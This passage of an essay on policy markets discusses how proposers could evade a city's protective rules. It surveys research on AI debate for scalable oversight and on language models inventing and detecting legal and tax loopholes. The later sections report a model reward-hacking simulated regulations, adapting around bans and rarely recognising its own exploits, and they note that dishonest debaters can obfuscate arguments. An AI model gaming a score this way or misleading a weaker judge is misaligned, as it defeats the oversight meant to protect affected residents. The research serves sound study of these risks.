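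A prize that large attracts people who don't examine the proposals they challenge. Suppose the court also wrongly upholds 2% of challenges to harmless proposals. Someone who challenged every proposal without reading it would win 5.9% of the time (80% of the 5% that are evasions, plus 2% of the rest). At $500,000 a win, he would earn an average of $29,500 per challenge, and the court would have to do all the research.

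The usual remedy is a bond that the challenger loses if her challenge fails. With a bond of $50,000, the careful challenger needs a slightly larger reward, $512,500, because she occasionally loses a good case. The careless one now loses about $16,800 per challenge. Making the loser pay the winner's legal costs has a similar effect, though nobody knows the amount in advance.

Bonds also keep out people who have good cases but no money. The 9,000 residents who would lose their homes could pay for the $20,000 inquiry with about $2.22 each, but somebody would have to organize them, and each would rather let the others pay. The city could waive the bond for people a policy directly threatens, or let them recover their costs if they win and owe nothing if they lose. Similarly, under American civil rights law, plaintiffs who win can usually recover their lawyers' fees, and those who lose seldom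 have to pay the other side's.

Rewards would not save the city money. With 30 proposals a year, it would pay careful challengers about $600,000 net of forfeited bonds, the same as 30 inquiries cost. The city could cover this by adding $20,000 to each proposer's fee. The advantage of rewards is that the city pays for results and outsiders can concentrate on the proposals they have reason to suspect.

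### Collusion between proposer and challenger

A $512,500 reward would also tempt a proposer to submit an obvious evasion and have a friend challenge it. The proposer would lose his $100,000 fee, but the pair would still gain $412,500. The city could prevent this by paying the reward from a bond that the proposer posts, since the pair would then only be moving their own money. But few honest proposers could put up half a million dollars, and any who did would risk losing it to a mistaken judgment.

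A proposer might also pay a challenger to keep quiet. American drug law gives the first company that successfully challenges a patent 180 days without competition from other generic manufacturers. Some patent owners found it cheaper to pay the challenger to drop its case, and in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) the Supreme Court ruled that such payments can violate competition law. A landlord who expects $5 million from an emptied district could similarly outbid a $512,500 reward. Silence costs him more if anyone may challenge the proposal, because he has to pay everyone who notices the evasion.

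He could instead have a friend bring a deliberately weak challenge and lose, but this works only if the first decision is final. Approval under Section 5 didn't prevent voters from suing later on other grounds, and the city could likewise hear a second challenge that raised a new argument.

### More proposals than reviewers

Anyone who wants to be safe from harmful proposals has to keep watching for them, and Hanson concedes that market prices don't reflect this work. People have already done it by the time traders compare adoption with rejection, so it doesn't affect either price. If the city's 20,000 poorer residents each spent ten minutes on each of 30 proposals a year, the total would be 100,000 hours.

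An official reviewer would save them some of this time but could be overwhelmed. Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive in a year, 50 of them evasions, and the reviewer can examine 100. If she picks at random and lets the rest through, she will catch sight of only about five evasions. If unexamined proposals have to wait instead, no evasion goes through unexamined, but about 855 harmless proposals are held up. Section 5 used the first default, letting a change go ahead unless the department objected within 60 days. The department handled between 4,500 and 5,500 submissions a year this way, though many were as simple as a new polling place.

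The city can shorten the queue by reviewing proposals after the markets have chosen them. Most proposals will fail in the markets and won't need review. Those that succeed are more likely to be evasions, because a search for high scores favors evasions. If one in four successful proposals is an evasion, a challenger needs a reward of $80,000 instead of $400,000 to cover her inquiries, before allowing for the court's errors. The city would still have to delay each winning policy while people examined it, which could matter for something urgent like a flood barrier.

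Some cases will remain doubtful after a thorough examination. Suppose the evidence is unclear for ten proposals, two of them evasions. If sponsors have to prove that their policies are harmless, the city blocks both evasions but loses eight good policies. If challengers have to prove harm, all ten pass. Putting the burden of proof on sponsors is better when an evasion does more than four times as much harm as losing a good policy. That seems likely when thousands of people could lose their homes, and much less likely for a parking fee. The burden could also shift during the case, as it does in employment law. A challenger would first have to show a substantial risk to a protected interest, and the sponsor would then have to answer it.

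### Can a judge who knows less reach the right answer?

All these arrangements depend on a judge who will usually understand the policy less than either side does. AI safety researchers have run experiments on this problem, because people may soon have to judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In a typical experiment, two advocates read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge has not read the story and sees only the arguments and the passages the advocates quote.

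*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested debates between human advocates. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the advocates. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Judges also became more accurate as the advocates became more persuasive, which suggests that skill helped the honest side more.

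These results depend partly on quotations that the judge can trust. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks with weaker models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for either side. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the advocates had read a text that the judge had not. Results were mixed on mathematics and logic questions, where everyone had the same information.

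Two more recent papers tested debate under harder conditions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which many already had strong opinions. Debate improved their accuracy by 4% to 10% compared with a single AI adviser. It helped people with mainstream views more than it helped skeptics, so a judge who already sympathizes with the landlord may learn less from the argument. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) set weaker AI overseers against stronger opponents. When the gap in general ability was large, the overseer succeeded in about 52% of debates, which was much better than the 9% to 14% in three other kinds of contest but little better than a coin toss.

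A dishonest advocate can also build an argument so long that the honest one can't find the faulty step, despite knowing the argument is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a theoretical remedy in which one side breaks its claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that an honest advocate can then win without working much harder than the opponent, provided that the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in those estimates. A forecast built from hundreds of small assumptions about who will move away may well fail that condition.

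A hearing on the withdrawal of services would partly resemble the story experiments, because the challenger could point to records of which homes depend on the water mains and how many residents own a car. The judge could check those records but could not look up whether 9,000 people will leave. Also, a landlord can usually afford a better advocate than his tenants can, whereas the researchers mostly gave both sides equal ability and time.

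## Does AI help those who seek loopholes more than those who close them?

Landlords and tenants can both afford a language model, and either could use one to search for harmful policies that the city's list doesn't cover. Researchers have measured how well models invent and recognize loopholes, mostly in tax law.

### Inventing a tax scheme

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reconstructs 36 known American tax schemes in enough detail for a lawyer to carry them out. Most came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, which leaves out the working details, so reconstructing each scheme took at least nine hours of expert time.

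In the hardest test, a model received the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, such as giving the taxpayer an $80 loss to deduct. It had to devise a complete scheme, which an expert graded. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 working schemes in 36 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 7. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new, as the researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier description of it. The scheme used a shared investment fund to pass most of a loss to one taxpayer and most of the matching gain to others.

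The models had a lot of help, because someone had already picked out the few passages of tax law that a scheme could exploit. The expert also judged each scheme by those passages, so a court that applied the economic substance doctrine might reject some of the schemes the expert said worked. But both models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. The 11 in 36 is best read as a dated lower bound for this task.

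### Recognizing a broken one

For each known scheme, the researchers also wrote a version with one step changed so that it could not work. They asked newer models whether these versions were "viable", meaning legally arguable even if a court might disagree. An expert would have said no every time. Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 of the 36 viable, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 14 viable, and o3 called 12 viable. The models could still tell genuine schemes from altered ones to some extent, since each accepted at least 34 of the 36 genuine ones.

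When asked whether a scheme was legally *correct*, these three models rejected every broken version. But the models had kept assuming convenient facts that would rescue a scheme, so the researchers rewrote the broken steps until the models rejected them all. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the models would reject a new bad scheme.

They were also poor at grading the schemes that o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented. Their grades correlated with the expert's at 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude Sonnet 4 graded half the schemes higher than the expert did.

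### Finding flaws that lawyers planted

*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested whether models can find a flaw in legislation without being told what it is. Lawyers spent 3 to 10 hours writing each puzzle, altering real legislation so that it still read sensibly but no longer worked. In one puzzle, slightly narrower definitions legalized conduct that the act was supposed to prohibit.

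Six models read the original and altered texts and looked for serious flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 10%, but the margin of error was 13.5 percentage points, so its true rate could be close to zero or above 20%. The others scored between about 2% and 7%.

The lawyers had cut each act down to the relevant sections, which made the task easier than searching a whole legal system. But they accepted only one answer per puzzle, so a model got no credit for finding a different flaw, even a real one. Sadler and Sherburn expect human experts to do much better but report no human scores.

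### Searching a simulated tax system

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a small set of tax and company laws into code and had a program try thousands of corporate structures. In their simulation, an American company with a patent could set up subsidiaries in several countries and license the patent among them.

The researchers compared structures that did the same business in the same four countries. Because of their legal form, some kept far more profit after tax than others, and the most profitable ones used two Dutch tax provisions unusually often. A second program then looked for what these structures had in common and recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

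This method needs no list of known tricks, because a large tax difference between equivalent businesses is suspicious in itself. A similar comparison would flag the city's withdrawal of services, which raises the metric even though nobody earns more.

However, Fratrič and colleagues knew which scheme they hoped to find and included the laws and countries it needs. They also found language models unreliable at turning law into code, which they call the main bottleneck. A city would have to turn its building regulations, bus timetable and school boundaries into code, and model how residents respond to changes in them.

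### A model that faces a growing list of bans

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, the closest to the city's situation. The researchers built 72 simulated systems of rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and put the loopholes back. They then trained a language model to propose plans that scored well under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it, much as the city council did after each evasion.

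In the 32 systems based on real regulations, the model found loopholes corresponding to 61% of the amendments that authorities made. In the simulation of American drug patents, it began with a loophole that Congress closed in 2003. It then found the payments to patent challengers that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and later some tactics that Congress has only considered banning.

In five simulations run for 100 rounds, the model kept finding loopholes until the end despite the bans, often by adapting an old trick to the wording of the latest ban. The highest scores mostly came early. Penalties within the score didn't work well either. Making them 20 times larger delayed the first loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones.

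The model may have memorized some of these loopholes, since news reports and policy documents describe them. Repeated sampling from the untrained model found 54% of the loopholes, so training added only about seven percentage points. Memorization can't explain everything, though, because in 20 simulations set in invented worlds, the untrained model found 61% of the planted loopholes and the trained one found 52%. Liu and colleagues tested only fairly small models that anyone can download, and their simulations included no court that could reject a plan.

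Their results on safeguards are discouraging for a policy market. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused requests for the highest score. A proposer would never need to ask for a loophole, because the market rewards the highest score. When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own loopholes, it identified only 37% of them as exploitative.

### Do governments test their bills this way?

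Estonia's parliament voted in December 2025 to lower the gambling tax, but a drafting error applied the tax only to "games of skill", so online casinos owed nothing for 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, puts the loss at about €2 million a month. According to Afisha Daily's *В Эстонии ошибка в законе отменила налог для онлайн-казино* (2026), finance ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff and members of parliament all missed the error. A gambling company's lawyer noticed it after the law took effect.

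Luukas Ilves, a former government official, then gave the act to Claude and Gemini. He said publicly that both immediately spotted the inconsistency, according to ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills*. This wasn't a blind test, since Ilves already knew that the act contained a mistake. He later built a prototype that checks every bill before parliament for errors such as inconsistent terms, broken cross-references and incorrect arithmetic. The prime minister urged parliament to adopt AI for these checks.

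The prototype rated 102 of 112 bills high risk, according to Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online*. Either most Estonian bills contain serious mistakes or most of the warnings are false alarms, and someone would have to read nearly all the bills to find out which. A tool of this kind would also miss the loophole in the city's ban on forced eviction, because the ban contains no drafting error. To find it, someone has to ask what else would raise mean income by making poorer people leave.

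Other governments mostly use AI on legislation to save work. Stokel-Walker reports that Italy's Senate uses it to group similar amendments and that New Zealand has tested it for drafting explanatory notes. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Virginia's governor ordered state agencies to use it to find regulations they could simplify. In the US Congress, AI has sometimes created work. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that lawyers there complain that correcting an AI-drafted bill takes longer than writing one themselves.

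Germany's constitution requires every government regulation to cite the statute that authorizes it, and provisions that go beyond the cited authority are void. Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used language models to look for such provisions. They found, for example, a July 2026 amendment that made the papers of a medical advisory council confidential. The amendment cited subsection 1 of the relevant statute, but the power to regulate the council is in subsection 1a, so the rule may be void.

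Ringe and Folkerts say they found a substantial number of flaws in German law that, as far as they know, nobody had recorded. They point out that courts deal with most such flaws through interpretation. Their blog post gives selected examples, so readers can't tell from it how often the AI models were wrong. The security expert Bruce Schneier has predicted since 2021 that AI systems would find loopholes in the law. In *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), he describes the German work as early but a sign of what is coming.

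### What a hundred attempts can find

A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort. If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a loophole and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat itself and some lists may have no loophole it can find. Suppose half of all lists have none, and each attempt on the others has a 4% chance of success. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is now only 49%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. Liu and colleagues saw similar diminishing returns. On average, the trained model's first successful plan covered 44% of the real amendments, its first five covered 57% and its first ten covered 61%. Its later plans added less than one percentage point in total.

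### The cost of checking

A search also produces many ideas that don't work. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 loopholes and 20 are real. A second model checks them and accepts all the real ones and half of the others, which is slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4 did with the broken tax schemes. Only 20 of the 510 loopholes it accepts, or about 4%, are real.

Someone then has to examine the 510 candidates. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, so five hours on each would cost about $5,000. An evader can stop at the first real loophole, while a defender who wants to find them all has to examine every candidate.

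| Checker | Candidates accepted | Evader's average cost to find one | Defender's cost to examine all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | about $238,000 | $5 million |
| Accepts half of the bad candidates | 510 | about $122,000 | $2.55 million |
| Accepts 5% of the bad candidates | 69 | about $17,000 | $345,000 |

Checking is therefore the bottleneck for both sides, but the defender pays about 20 times as much. A better checker reduces both sides' costs by roughly the same proportion, which may help the defender more. A city might be able to afford $345,000 for the search but not $2.55 million, while a landlord who expects to make $5 million from an emptied district could afford any of the evader's costs.

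The bottleneck is much less severe when more of the candidates are real. If a model did as well as o1-preview, with 11 real schemes in 36, the checker that accepts half of the bad ones would produce a list in which nearly half the schemes were real.

Checkers might also improve if they relied less on a language model's judgment. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) proposes that language models translate statutes into code and suggest possible flaws for a logic program to verify. On its own, GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods. But the logic program is only as reliable as the translation, which was the weak point for Fratrič and colleagues.

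In a policy market, the fee for a proposal determines who checks it. At Hanson's illustrative $100,000, a proposer would rather pay a lawyer $5,000 than submit a policy that the court will reject. If the fee were $1,000, the proposer would save money by submitting candidates unchecked and letting the court find the one that works. The landlord would need about 24 submissions on average, at a cost of $24,000 instead of $122,000, and the court would have to examine them all. AI can also produce objections cheaply, so a court might have to deal with many weak challenges too. Stokel-Walker quotes a researcher who points out that a British tool already uses AI to object to planning applications.

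### Who can act on a discovery first?

Defenders have the advantage before a list takes effect. The council can run the same search as the landlord and fix the text while a fix takes only a few words. It also knows what each ban is meant to protect, so it can tell the model which harms to look for. Liu and colleagues recommend such testing before rules take effect, provided human experts verify the results.

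The defender may not need to find every loophole, either. If a search turned up five ways of emptying a district, the council could see what they had in common and write one constraint that covered them all. The twentyfold difference in cost assumes that each loophole needs its own ban. But the bans in the simulations often dealt with the wording of a plan and left the underlying trick available, so the council would have to draft its constraint more carefully to gain this advantage.

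Once the list is in force, evaders have the advantage, because they need to succeed only once and amendments take time. Estonia's parliament promised to correct its gambling tax within a month, which is fast for a legislature, but the delay would still have cost about €2 million. Sadler and Sherburn describe a slower case from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several members, including the deputy prime minister, turned out to hold another nationality without having realized it. Resolving the crisis took about 18 months.

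Under Hanson's illustrative rules, the markets could approve a policy after two weeks. A city might make its list hard to amend so that a temporary majority can't weaken it, but that would also make the list slow to repair. The landlord could use a loophole long before the council closed it, unless the city delayed adoption while someone reviewed the policy.

Publishing a loophole helps both the people who would exploit it and the people who would close it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 schemes to researchers at the IRS but published only five, along with the apparently new one. Ringe and Folkerts published only flaws that they thought nobody could use to cause serious harm. Secrecy gives a government time to amend the law, but that time shrinks as models improve, because anyone with a similar model can repeat the search.
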